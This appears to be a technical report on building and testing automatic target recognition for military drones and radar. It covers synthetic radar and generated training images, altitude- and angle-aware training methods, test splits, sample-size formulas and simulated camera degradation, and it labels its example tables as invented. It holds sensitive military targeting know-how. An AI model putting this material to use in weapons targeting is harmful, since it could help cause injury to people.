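Radar simulation has to model how pulses bounce between the parts of a vehicle and the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SAMPLE data set pairs simulated images of ten vehicles with real ones, many of them from MSTAR. Its makers used photographs and notes from the original flights to match the position of hatches and equipment to within about 3 centimetres, the radar's wavelength. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, differences remained because the simulated ground is flat and empty, the physics is approximate, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. A network trained on real images almost always identified vehicles correctly in real images taken from a similar angle, but accuracy dropped sharply when the network was trained only on simulated images.

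Other researchers raised the synthetic-only score with better training methods, but the close match between the vehicles turned out to account for much of their success. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, reran those methods under less favourable conditions. They stopped aligning each real vehicle with its simulated twin and added other versions of two of the vehicles to the test. They also made their own simulated set with a French defence ministry simulator, MOCEM, using vehicle models from the internet that differed from the real vehicles in size, equipment and turret position. The table gives the best accuracy on real images in per cent:

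| Simulated training images | Real test images | Accuracy | With random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, aligned | 91 | – |
| SAMPLE | SAMPLE, unaligned and with other versions | 49 | 66 |
| MOCEM | MSTAR | 27 | 54 |
| MOCEM, with randomised conditions | MSTAR | – | 75 |

For the last row, the team randomly varied the resolution, noise, background and vehicle position, and deleted some of the brightest points. This technique, called domain randomisation, is meant to make the simulated images so varied that real ones fall within their range. It scored 7 points higher than the best single setting for background brightness and 25 points higher than the worst. A military rarely knows the right background in advance, so the comparison with the worst setting may be closer to its situation. Adversarial training, which adds small disturbances calculated to make the network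 fail, also produced a large gain.

The 75% score is well below the 99% that networks reach after training on real MSTAR images, but those networks see the same vehicles on the same ground in training and testing. Shaya showed that a network can identify a vehicle from the ground alone, a shortcut that a network trained on simulated images cannot learn. In another test by Camus and colleagues, networks trained on real images of one T-72 correctly classified 93% of images of that tank and 72% of images of other T-72s. Their simulation-trained networks correctly classified 77% of images of T-72s of all versions. The network designs differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real images of a different individual vehicle may be no better for training than simulated ones.

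In 2022, simulating 21,600 training images took two weeks on two ordinary computers. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, simulated the same number in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. Their process also avoids the shrinking error described above, because it applies the radar sensor's blur to a finely sampled image before reducing the image to its final pixel size.

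The extra speed let them test how the ground affects the result. They simulated the same vehicles from the same angles on different surfaces and measured accuracy on real MSTAR images:

| Simulated ground | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat | 79.4% |
| Rough, nine versions | 82.3–86.4% |
| All nine rough versions mixed | 86.5% |

Training on a mix of surfaces worked as well as training on the best single surface, and did not require knowing in advance which one was best. MSTAR's vehicles apparently all stood in one field, so tests on these real images cannot show how well the networks would perform on other ground. In a further test on simulated images, networks trained on one surface scored almost 4 points lower on the others.

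All the MOCEM and Salsa training images had depression angles of 16° to 18°, and the real test images were at 15°. The simulators could produce views at 60° just as easily, but these experiments do not show whether networks trained on such views would recognise real vehicles from that angle. ATRNet-STAR's real images at 15° to 60° could be used to test this for civilian vehicles.

### Images from generative models

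Building models and scenes by hand is slow, and generative models offer a faster alternative. Most recent ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from real images and can then turn pure noise into a new image, guided by text or a layout of boxes. Hofmeijer and colleagues distinguish between generating whole scenes, inserting objects into real scenes, and changing the look of an existing image. They report that inserting vehicles into drone images improved detection of rare types. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) adapts a generator to each class of military vehicle, using only a few real examples.

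Adding generated images often helps only a little when plenty of real images exist. In *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2025), a detector trained on real overhead images had a mean average precision of 52.8. Training only on generated images gave 45.7, and a half-and-half mixture gave 50.7. Adding an equal number of generated images to the full real set raised the score to 54.4, and adding three times as many raised it only to 54.8. A generator learns from existing images, so it can rearrange what they contain but has no reliable information about views they lack.

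A broader test, *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026), added generated images to six data sets and found no dependable benefit. Results differed between data sets, and filtering out poor images did not consistently help. The larger gains were on specialised subjects, possibly because the detectors' earlier training had covered these less well. Each condition used only one set of generated images, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

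Generators can also make rendered images look more realistic while keeping their exact labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models*, a project involving the Army Research Laboratory, tried this with 500 rendered images and 20 real ones from each of four drone collections. Their method first copies the colours and light of the real images, then sharpens each person, and finally deletes people who look unnatural. The table gives AP50 on real images:

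| Treatment of rendered images | Okutama-Action | Semantic Drone | VisDrone | Manipal-UAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 47.8 |
| Colours and light only | 30.3 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 51.4 |
| Colours and light, people sharpened | 67.8 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 50.8 |
| All three steps | 68.2 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 53.8 |

Changing only the overall look lowered the score on three of the four collections, because it distorted people who covered only a few pixels. The full method beat untreated images on all four, but some results are erratic. Sharpening people without the other steps gave the best score on Manipal-UAV (57.8) but cut the Okutama-Action score to 38.6. With only 20 real images per collection, it would take repeated runs to establish how much each step helps.

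### New views from existing photographs

If a drone has photographed a place from many positions, software can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and render it from new ones. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a network that gives the colour and opacity of any point. Gaussian splatting uses a huge number of small, translucent ellipsoids instead. Both calculate a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight:

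pixel colour = sum over points of (colour × opacity × share of light that nearer points let through)

Software builds a neural radiance field (NeRF), a 3D model of a scene, by adjusting the model until its renderings match photographs of the scene. *UAV-Sim* (2023) used NeRFs to add new views to drone training sets, and reports that mean average precision improved by 55.85% for static scenes and 12.4% for scenes with movement. Moving people are harder to reconstruct because each photograph shows them in a different position.

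These methods work much better between existing viewpoints than beyond them. Photographs taken at 25° and 45° from several sides show most of what a view at 35° would contain, but adjusting images cannot recover the far side of a truck if no photograph shows it. *VDGS* (2026) notes that uneven camera coverage makes large aerial reconstructions less reliable.

*Leveraging NeRF-Rendered Images for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) attempted a more extreme change in viewpoint, from street level to overhead. Adding overhead views rendered by the same splatting model made no significant difference, presumably because they added no new information. Views from a separate NeRF that assumed flat ground helped, filling many of the holes in the rendered roads. This improvement depended on an assumption about the scene that may be safe for a road but not for an unknown vehicle.

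Researchers have only begun to measure how well these methods work across different flight patterns. *Feed-Forward Gaussian Splatting from Sparse Aerial Views* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 18,432 frames from six scenes, with varied altitudes, camera angles and flight paths. The benchmark measures how closely the rendered images and distances match the reference, so a detector trained on the images would still need its own test.

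### Measuring the gap between simulated and real images

The most direct way to measure the gap is to train one model on real images and another on simulated images, then compare their scores on the same real images. For finding aircraft in RarePlanes, the difference was 18.4 AP points, which reflects the whole process, including the choice of scenes and training method. To isolate the effect of the simulator, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared the accuracy on real images of models trained with MOCEM and Salsa, keeping the vehicle models, materials and training method the same. Training on both together reached almost 88% accuracy, which is consistent with their idea that the two simulators make different errors.

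Such tests require real images and a new training run for every candidate set. A common substitute is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a standard network calculates from each set. With just one feature, it would be:

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

A low FID means the two sets of images have similar statistics, but not that they are equally good for training. A person measuring 20 by 40 pixels covers only 0.04% of a high-definition frame, so the FID for whole images mostly reflects the background. When Li and colleagues changed only the colours and light, this FID improved from 320 to 235, although detection became worse. When they also sharpened the people, it rose to 323, but detection recovered. The FID for small patches around the people was a better guide, rising from 104 to 107 when detection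 became worse and falling to 69 when it recovered.

*Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) cites several studies in which detectors trained on image sets with similar FID values differed greatly in quality. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) therefore favours judging generated images by how much they improve task performance rather than by how realistic they look.

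### When synthetic variety misleads

Simulated images can fill every cell of a planning grid and still omit details that affect accuracy. The radar images with flat ground and those with rough ground both covered every half-degree around each vehicle, but networks trained on the flat-ground images were up to 7 points less accurate. A coverage tool that counted only angles would have given both sets the same score. The 4,600 rendered images in the Archangel experiment covered the whole range of altitudes and radii, but the larger detectors overfitted to them because they all showed one character in one desert.

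Simulated images can also contain the wrong mix of objects. Li and colleagues note that a rendered scene may contain hundreds of pedestrians, whereas a real drone image typically shows fewer than ten. Adding more scenes of the same kind would reinforce the error. The right kind of variety does help. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an experiment in which increasing the variation among simulated military vehicles further improved a detector trained on a few real images.

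Filling only the empty cells creates another risk. Suppose a team has real high-altitude images of trucks but none of tanks, and renders the missing tanks. Every rendered image then shows a tank, so the network can identify tanks in training by unnaturally smooth textures or sharp edges without learning their shape. A real tank lacks those traces, so the network may label it a truck. Rendering trucks in the same numbers and scenes removes most of this clue. The team should also record which images are synthetic, because a cell with only rendered tanks provides no evidence of how real tanks look from that altitude.

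## Training methods that use recorded altitude and angle

Most drones log their altitude from a barometer or GPS, and their camera's angle from the gimbal, the motorised mount that holds it. Planners can use this metadata to find gaps in a training set. Engineers can also use it during training to remove signs of altitude and angle from the features the network calculates, so that a truck produces similar features from any height. Alternatively, they can give the network the altitude or angle so that it can adjust for it.

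### Removing altitude and angle from the features

Wu and colleagues took the removal approach with their Nuisance Disentangled Feature Transform (NDFT), which they added to the Faster R-CNN detector they had tested on UAVDT. The network's earlier layers act as a feature extractor, and a detection branch uses the extracted features to draw boxes. Three other branches use the same features to predict the altitude (low, medium or high), the view (front, side or above) and the time of day (day or night), with the metadata as training labels.

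The guessing branches learn to guess well, while the extractor learns to defeat them without harming detection. Training alternates between two objectives:

extractor and detection branch: minimise detection loss + γ₁ × N(altitude) + γ₂ × N(view) + γ₃ × N(light)

guessing branches: minimise the error of their guesses

The detection loss measures errors in the boxes and classes. N is the negative entropy of a branch's guess, which is the sum of p × ln p over the possible answers, where p is the probability the branch gives each answer. N is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. If the altitude branch gives 90% to "high" and 5% to each of the other two answers, N is −0.39. If it gives a third to each, N is −1.10. The extractor can therefore lower its loss by discarding whatever reveals the altitude. Each γ sets the weight of N relative to the detection loss.

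Wu and colleagues found that training tends to break down under a more obvious design, in which the extractor maximises the guessing branches' error. That design is also logically flawed, because a branch that outputs "low" for every high-altitude image is always wrong but still reveals the altitude.

For each batch of images, the software first updates the extractor and the detection branch. If any guessing branch is then right no more than 90% of the time, the software trains the guessing branches until they improve. Without this training, the branches could guess wrong even if the extractor had removed little information. Every 1,000 steps, the software also resets the guessing branches and retrains them. The finished detector doesn't use these branches, so it needs no metadata in flight.

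The table gives AP on UAVDT after removing different conditions:

| Removed | Overall | High altitude | View from above | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.6 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 52.1 |
| Altitude | 45.9 | 15.7 | 24.6 | 45.8 |
| View | 46.2 | 16.6 | 25.6 | 56.7 |
| Light | 46.6 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 59.7 |
| Altitude and view | 46.9 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 59.2 |
| Altitude and light | 46.6 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 59.8 |
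| View and light | 46.0 | 15.4 | 24.4 | 53.4 |
| All three | 47.9 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 64.2 |

Removing all three conditions raised night AP by 12 points but high-altitude AP by only 2. Removing altitude alone lowered high-altitude AP at all four weights the team tried.

One possible reason is that altitude and apparent size carry much of the same information, and a detector needs an object's size to draw its box. A scene's overall brightness is a poor guide to where a vehicle is, so the network can discard it more safely. In another experiment, whose results are consistent with this explanation, Wu and colleagues trained the extractor to help the guessing branches instead of defeating them. High-altitude AP was 18.3, compared with 16.1 for the version of NDFT they tested alongside it, but overall AP was lower, at 45.7 compared with 46.8.

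The table only partly fits this explanation. Removing only view or only light also lowered high-altitude AP, and in both cases removing altitude as well raised it. Scarce data may explain more. *Diminishing Domain Bias by Leveraging Domain Labels in Object Detection on UAVs* (Kiefer, Messmer and Zell, 2021) reports that only about 1% of UAVDT's training images come from high altitude, so the score could easily vary by a few points between training runs. Wu and colleagues give one score per setting, which makes both the 3-point drop and the 2-point gain weak evidence. Detail lost at high altitude also limits what any training method can achieve.

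NDFT did better on VisDrone, another drone collection, where it raised mean average precision from 48.4 to 52.8. However, that was the best result from six weights, which the team compared on the same images it used for the final score. In a more convincing test, the team kept the features learned on UAVDT and retrained only the detector's last layer on VisDrone. Average precision for vehicles was 79.5 with NDFT and 75.3 without it. A detector trained entirely on VisDrone scored 76.8, so the NDFT features worked well on new footage.

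Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Boost UAV-based Ojbect Detection via Scale-Invariant Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Learning*, removed altitude information more selectively. They split the features of the layer that detects small objects into two halves. One half learns to predict the altitude band, and a penalty discourages correlation between the two halves. The detector then uses only the second half to detect small objects. YOLOv7's AP rose from 31.5 to 37.5 on the team's own drone images, from 13.3 to 14.1 on a second collection and from 31.8 to 34.6 on a simulated one.

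Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues applied the split to every layer that feeds the detector. They suspect that the network needs size information to combine coarse and fine features, which supports the first explanation for NDFT's trouble with altitude. None of their images were taken above 80 metres, so the gains may not extend to higher altitudes.

### Resizing images to a common scale

The simplest way to use altitude is to calculate the GSD and resize each image to match the training images:

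resizing factor = GSD of the new image ÷ GSD of the training images

If a model is trained on images taken at 200 metres with the example camera, a 4.5-metre vehicle is 67 pixels long in its training images. An image taken at 100 metres is resized by a factor of 0.5, which shrinks the vehicle from 135 pixels to 67. An image taken at 400 metres is resized by a factor of 2, which enlarges the vehicle from 34 pixels to 67 but adds no detail. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) tests models only on images coarser than their training images, because shrinking finer ones is trivial.

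Resizing the whole image by a single factor works poorly for oblique views. If a camera tilted to 45° covers 25° on either side of its line of sight, a vehicle at the near edge of the image appears about 2.7 times as wide as the same vehicle at the far edge. The software would have to resize different parts of the image by different amounts.

Resizing can also reduce the cost of tiling, which requires running the detector on every tile. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, used altitude to decide how many pixels each image needs:

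image width = 2 × altitude × tan(field of view ÷ 2) × √(pixels needed ÷ area of object)

The part before the square root is the width of ground in view, and the square root is the number of pixels needed per metre. A swimmer with an area of 0.48 square metres who must cover at least 80 pixels requires 12.9 pixels per metre. From 60 metres, a camera with a 65° field of view covers a 76-metre width of water, so the image needs to be about 986 pixels wide. The original image is 3,840 pixels wide and would have to be split into about 32 overlapping tiles. Shrinking it to 1,152 pixels, the next size up from 986 that the team used, reduces the number of tiles to four.

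Ahmed and Pizarro tested the idea on SeaDronesSee, the collection of drone images taken over water. Their two altitude-based versions differ in how much they shrink the images:

| Method | AP | AP50 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk to 640 pixels | 16 | 35 | 7.0 |
| Tiles at full resolution | 34 | 62 | 0.6 |
| Altitude-based size, more shrinking | 25 | 48 | 2.6 |
| Altitude-based size, less shrinking | 27 | 52 | 1.9 |

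Using altitude made tiling three to four times faster, but full-resolution tiles were still the most accurate. Ahmed and Pizarro report that their method beat those tiles on small objects, with an AP50 of 47 compared with 42. That comparison is doubtful because they apparently sorted objects by size in pixels after resizing. Shrinking moved many medium objects into the small group, so the two scores cover different sets of objects.

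### Giving the network the scale

Engineers can also leave the image alone and give the network its GSD. Reed, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-MAE*, did this with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches. Such a network normally receives a code for each patch's position, made from sine and cosine waves. Reed and colleagues multiplied the position by the GSD:

code = sin((g ÷ G) × position ÷ 10000^(2i/D))

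Here g is the image's GSD, G is a reference GSD of 1 metre, D is the length of the code, and i selects which of its waves the formula gives. The code measures position in metres on the ground instead of pixels, so the tenth patch from the edge at a GSD of 0.3 metres gets the same code as the fifth patch at 0.6 metres.

The team hid three quarters of each training image, trained the network to reconstruct it, and then used the network's features to classify land use. Adding the new code to an ordinary network helped more on coarser images, raising accuracy from 72.8% to 75.4% at half resolution and from 77.8% to 78.5% at the original resolution.

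Varied training images can make the GSD code unnecessary. *Cross-Scale MAE* (2024) describes a network trained on several resized versions of each image, and adding the code lowered its performance. The same code improved SatMAE, whose training did not compare different scales.

Newer systems estimate the GSD themselves. In *LEVIRDet*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that predicts the GSD from the image and uses it to adjust its search for objects. The training set had 174,488 overhead images containing 2.56 million labelled objects. On nine other benchmarks, the complete system averaged 80.6, compared with 75.5 for the best competing method, which had trained on each benchmark's own images. The training set was also much larger and more varied than earlier ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the GSD prediction.

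Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapter, Every Resolution*, argue that simply writing "0.4 m resolution" in a vision-language model's prompt does not make it process the image differently. Their system, ScaleEarth, instead uses the GSD to turn groups of added weights up or down:

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(τ − log₁₀ GSD)))

For the group meant for fine detail, α starts at 5 and τ at 0, though training can change both. At these starting values, the gate is 0.99 at a GSD of 10 centimetres, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.01 at 10 metres. ScaleEarth scored 59.4 on a benchmark of very large overhead images, 5.2 points above the best specialised model. In a controlled comparison with the same number of training examples, changing the method helped more than changing the training dataset. The task was answering questions about images, so the result may not apply to detectors.

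### Separate experts for each condition

Kiefer and colleagues first trained an ordinary detector on all the images, then froze its early layers and made a copy of the later ones for each altitude band, angle band or time of day. They then trained each copy, called an expert, only on images from its own condition. In flight, the drone's sensor readings determine which expert to use. Only one expert runs at a time, so detection is no slower.

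On UAVDT, experts for different angles reached an overall AP of 48.6, compared with 47.9 for NDFT. On views from above, they scored 31.6, compared with 28.8. On VisDrone, NDFT scored higher, with 52.8 compared with 49.9 for the best experts, from almost the same baseline. Neither strategy is clearly better on these results. Kiefer and colleagues describe NDFT's training as slow and unstable, whereas most of their experts added only about a tenth to the training time.

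On VisDrone, giving each altitude a completely separate network lowered high-altitude AP50 from 36.0 to 35.5, probably because the high-altitude network overfitted to its few images. Sharing the first four stages of layers raised AP50 to 37.5, so the experts benefited from images taken at other altitudes.

Precise metadata also improved detection. On 2,900 images of people on grass, taken from 4 to 103 metres, a small detector's AP50 rose from 82.0 to 86.2 with three altitude experts and to 87.9 with six. Few public collections record conditions this precisely, but more are appearing. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) provides 13,353 pairs of visible and infrared drone images labelled by altitude, angle, time, weather, light and setting, and a detector that uses these labels.

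*SeaDronesSee* (Varga, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) tested five angle experts and five altitude experts. Averaged over the bands, the angle experts raised AP50 by 3.1 points and the altitude experts by 0.8. The largest gain, 9.2 points, was for nearly horizontal views, which were rare in the training set. A likely reason angle experts helped more is that standard detectors already have separate layers for large and small objects, but no equivalent for different angles.

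### When metadata can replace varied images

Resizing can make up for some altitudes missing from the training data, because an object's size in an image changes predictably with altitude. A team whose training images were all taken from 200 metres can use its detector at 100 metres by shrinking the new images, provided that the camera points down. No similar calculation can make up for missing viewing angles, because an overhead image does not show the side of a truck.

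The other methods have to learn the effect of altitude or angle from examples. If every training image comes from one altitude, NDFT's altitude branch has no differences to learn, and an expert for any other altitude has no training images. At another altitude, a scale-aware network would receive a GSD absent from its training data, and its response would be unpredictable. Even a few examples may not be enough. Altitude experts did not change high-altitude AP on UAVDT, which stayed at 24.1, and Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to the near absence of high-altitude images.

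Angelidis and colleagues observe that methods using metadata tend to help least where the geometry is hardest. However, results on the nearly horizontal views in SeaDronesSee show that these methods can help a great deal when a condition is rare but still has enough examples. A military with some oblique images could therefore use angle experts to make better use of them, but one with none would first have to collect or simulate some.

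### When the metadata is wrong or missing

Wrong metadata can be worse than none. When the drone in the earlier example flies 200 metres above its 800-metre plateau, vehicles already appear at the right size for a model trained on images taken from 200 metres. Software that used the drone's height above sea level, 1,000 metres, would enlarge the image fivefold and make each vehicle 337 pixels long. *Altitude-Adaptive UAV-to-Map Image Matching for Aerial Geo-Localization* (2026) avoids this error in its flight data by subtracting the ground's elevation from the barometer's altitude. This requires a terrain map and the drone's position, and GPS jamming could make the position unavailable.

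The relative error in altitude matters more than the error in metres. A 5-metre error changes the calculated GSD by 50% at an altitude of 10 metres but by only 1% at 500 metres. A small error can select the wrong expert only near the boundary between two bands, where both experts have trained on fairly similar images. A large error could select an expert trained on completely different views. NDFT avoids these risks in flight because it uses the recorded values only in training, although wrong labels there would weaken the branches that learn to predict them.

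When an image's altitude wasn't recorded, engineers can estimate its scale from objects of known size. Ahmed and Pizarro had 3,172 images with no recorded altitude, and they estimated that most were taken from above 200 metres by comparing the same boats across images. Such estimates are less reliable when the camera angle varies. Liu and colleagues grouped images by the average size of the cars in them, but many images were placed in the wrong altitude group because distant cars look small in an oblique view, even from a low-flying drone.

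A network can estimate the GSD from the whole image instead, but it may fail on unfamiliar scenes. Open water or unbroken forest also offers few clues to scale. ScaleEarth therefore estimates both the GSD and the uncertainty of that estimate, and uses a default scale when the uncertainty is high. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty is high when the GSD estimate is poor.

Kiefer et al. and Varga et al. acknowledge that their recorded altitudes and angles contain sensor errors, but did not measure how much these errors affected detection. A military could measure this by adding known errors to the metadata of its test images and checking how quickly detection scores fall as the errors grow.

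## Testing a model condition by condition

A test overstates a detector's accuracy if its images are nearly the same as the training images. Suppose a team puts a random fifth of the frames from a drone video into the test set and trains on the rest. About 4% of the test frames (0.2 × 0.2) will have both neighbouring frames in the test set too. The other 96% will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. A network that has memorised the vehicles and ground in that video will score well but may still fail at the next site.

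Testers can avoid this by assigning whole flights, instead of frames, to training or testing. But two flights over one field on the same afternoon show the same vehicles in the same light, so the choice of split determines what the score measures:

| Kept separate between training and test | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Frames only | Recognition of scenes the model has already seen |
| Flights | New flights over familiar places |
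| Flights and places | New places, in familiar seasons and weather |
| Flights, places and dates | New places on new days |
| All of these and individual vehicles | New places, days and vehicles of known types |

The last row matters because vehicles of the same type differ from one another, as Camus and colleagues' radar tests on several T-72s showed. Flights can also be linked indirectly. If flights A and B cover the same field, and flights B and C film the same tank, all three belong on the same side of the split.

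Neighbouring training and test areas need a gap between them. For *AerialMetric*, a benchmark for estimating distances from drone images, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed more than 4,400 frames within 50 metres of their test regions. Oblique cameras may need a wider gap. At a height of 150 metres, a camera tilted to 45° points at ground 150 metres ahead, so a training flight could film the test area from well outside a 50-metre buffer.

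### Holding out a whole condition

To test a model at an unfamiliar altitude, testers have to exclude that altitude from its training data entirely. Using the truck grid from the section on planning, they could train one model on images from 100 to 800 metres and another on the same total number of images from all five altitudes, then test both at 1,600 metres. As in Van Etten's resolution experiment, the gap between the two models would show how much performance drops because the condition is unfamiliar, separate from any drop caused by lost detail.

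Leaving out 400 metres would be an easier test, because the model would train on altitudes above and below it. A good result would justify wider spacing between training altitudes, but it would not show how well the model works above the highest one.

The team must not use the held-out images to choose the model either, or they will inflate its score, as in the experiments of Uselis and colleagues. After the experiment, the team can train its final model on every condition it has.

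### Changing one condition at a time

Part of AerialMetric is a good example of how to test each condition separately. Song and colleagues flew a drone along 16 automated routes at each of four sites: a building, a lawn, a farm and a factory. Each route used a different combination of look angle (0°, 15°, 30° or 45°), altitude (80 or 120 metres) and field of view (63° or 83°). Testers can change one setting while keeping the others fixed, so a different mix of scenes cannot explain a change in the score. The UAVDT drone footage does not allow this, because its altitudes and views change together. Because AerialMetric's routes cover every combination, testers can also check whether tilting the camera lowers the score more at 120 metres than at 80.

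The benchmark tests how well a model estimates the distance to each pixel from a single image, so its scores do not apply to detectors. Existing models, trained mostly on ground-level images, lost accuracy sharply between 80 and 120 metres. They also did badly on images taken both straight down and at 45°, so their accuracy did not simply fall as the angle grew. The team then trained one of them, MoGe2, further on mostly aerial images. The share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance rose from 20.0% to 83.9%, and varied little with altitude or angle.

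The design has two weaknesses. The two fields of view come from different cameras, whose pixels cover about 1.2 and 2.6 centimetres of ground from 80 metres, so the sensor and resolution change along with the field of view. Each type of scene is also represented by a single site, so the result for "farm" describes only one farm.

### How many objects a claim needs

Suppose a detector finds each object with probability p, independently of the others. The recall that testers measure on n objects then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and about 95% of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value. Rearranging gives the number of objects needed for a chosen margin of error:

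objects needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a recall of 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 objects. A separate estimate for each of 40 conditions takes about 5,500:

| Margin | Objects, if recall is 0.9 | Objects, if recall is 0.5 | Objects for 40 conditions, if recall is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 35 | 96 | 1,400 |
| ±0.05 | 138 | 384 | 5,500 |
| ±0.02 | 864 | 2,401 | 35,000 |
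| ±0.01 | 3,457 | 9,604 | 138,000 |

Testing all 5,760 cells of the truck grid to within 0.05 would take almost 800,000 trucks. Testing two conditions at a time is more realistic. Altitude and camera direction have 40 combinations, more than any other two conditions in the grid. About 5,500 trucks spread evenly over the grid would provide 138 for each of those combinations, and more for each combination of any other two conditions. Each score would average over the other four conditions, so the tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

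These figures assume that results for different objects are independent. If all 138 trucks come from one flight and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about nine, and the margin grows from 0.05 to 0.19. With ten trucks per flight and the same correlation, testers would need 263 trucks from 27 flights to keep the margin at 0.05.

Claims of very high recall need more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 0.99, testers could use 299 independent objects, and the detector would have to find every one. To show at the same confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 square kilometres, testers need images of about 300 square kilometres of ground without targets, and the detector must raise no false alarms. These formulas don't apply to average precision (AP), because it is not a simple share of objects. Testers can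 estimate its margin of error by recalculating it many times on random selections of the test flights.

### The worst condition beside the average

In AerialMetric, MoGe2 averaged 83.9% but scored only 54.2% at the farm. The lawn, where it scored 94.0%, supplied 40% of the images, which raised its average. Another model, UniDepthV2, scored higher at the farm (57.9%) but far lower at the other three sites. A user who works mainly over farmland could easily choose the wrong model by comparing averages.

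Military users also cannot count on a fixed mix of conditions. An adversary who learns that a detector fails on vehicles under trees or at dusk can park under trees and move at dusk. The detector's score in its worst condition then predicts its performance better than its average score does.

However, the lowest of many scores tends to understate the model's true performance in that condition. If the true recall were 0.9 in all 40 conditions and testers measured each with 138 objects, the lowest score would typically be about 0.84 by chance. Testers should therefore retest the worst condition on new images. If images taken in that condition contain too little detail for any model, the remedy is to exclude the condition from the approved uses.

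### Simulating a different camera

Flying every camera at every distance is expensive, so testers also degrade existing images by computer. Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, an open-source package developed with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, automates this. It uses pyBSM, a library that models how light travels through the air and a camera. The inputs include the lens's focal length and aperture, the pixel pitch, how efficiently the sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and the GSD of the original image.

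NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* divides image degradation into three stages. The software first simulates changes to the scene before it reaches the sensor, then adds the sensor's blur, noise and rounding of brightness values, and finally simulates later processing such as compression.

For blur, the software uses an optical transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives in patterns of each size. Vibration of the camera, or jitter, has a simple one:

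contrast kept = e^(−2π² × (s ÷ w)²)

Here s is the typical distance the vibration shifts the view on the ground, and w is the combined width of one dark and one light stripe. Kitware's example uses a jitter of 8 millionths of a radian and a GSD of 3 centimetres. At a distance of 5,000 metres, that jitter would shift the view by 4 centimetres. The pattern would keep 92% of its contrast if w were 60 centimetres, 58% if it were 24 centimetres, and 11% if it were 12 centimetres. An image of a truck would therefore lose much of its fine detail but keep the outline.

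Testers then run the same detector on each degraded version of the images and plot its score against the strength of the degradation. Here is an invented result for growing distance:

| Simulated distance | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km | 5 km | 6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Recall barely changes up to 3 kilometres and then falls sharply. A sudden drop like this is especially worrying because a small increase in distance makes the detector miss many more targets. Beyond 5 kilometres the recall curve is flat because the detector has already lost nearly all the information it needs. A curve that rises again as images get worse may mean that the model has overfitted to particular conditions. If the curves of two models cross, the better choice depends on the distance at which the military will use them.

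NRTK advises testers to decide before the test how large a drop matters. A loss of 2% might be acceptable for counting vehicles but not for identifying threats. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, similarly concludes that end users have as much say as developers and test organisations in defining how much testing is enough.

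NRTK's developers say these curves cannot establish how a model will perform in operations. *Validation and Trust* (2026), updated in February, describes the toolkit's simulated changes as "indicative rather than authoritative". The developers had verified that the code calculates correctly and gives repeatable results, but were still comparing its output with real degraded images. They warn against relying on the toolkit alone to judge a model, and against using it for certification or precise predictions of real-world performance.

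The toolkit applies effects one after another, whereas haze, blur and noise act together in a real camera. Its default settings assume colour images in visible light, so infrared and radar images need different settings. Like any method that alters existing photographs, it cannot supply a new viewpoint, so it is more useful for testing resolution than viewing angle.

Even an accurate score for the model may not predict how useful the whole system will be. The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

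### From scores to an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the range of conditions within which a model has met its required performance. Suppose the army requires a recall of at least 0.80 and its testers measure the following, using 138 independent trucks for each invented figure:

| Altitude | 0–25° | 25–40° | 40–50° | 50–60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
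| 400 m | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 800 m | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

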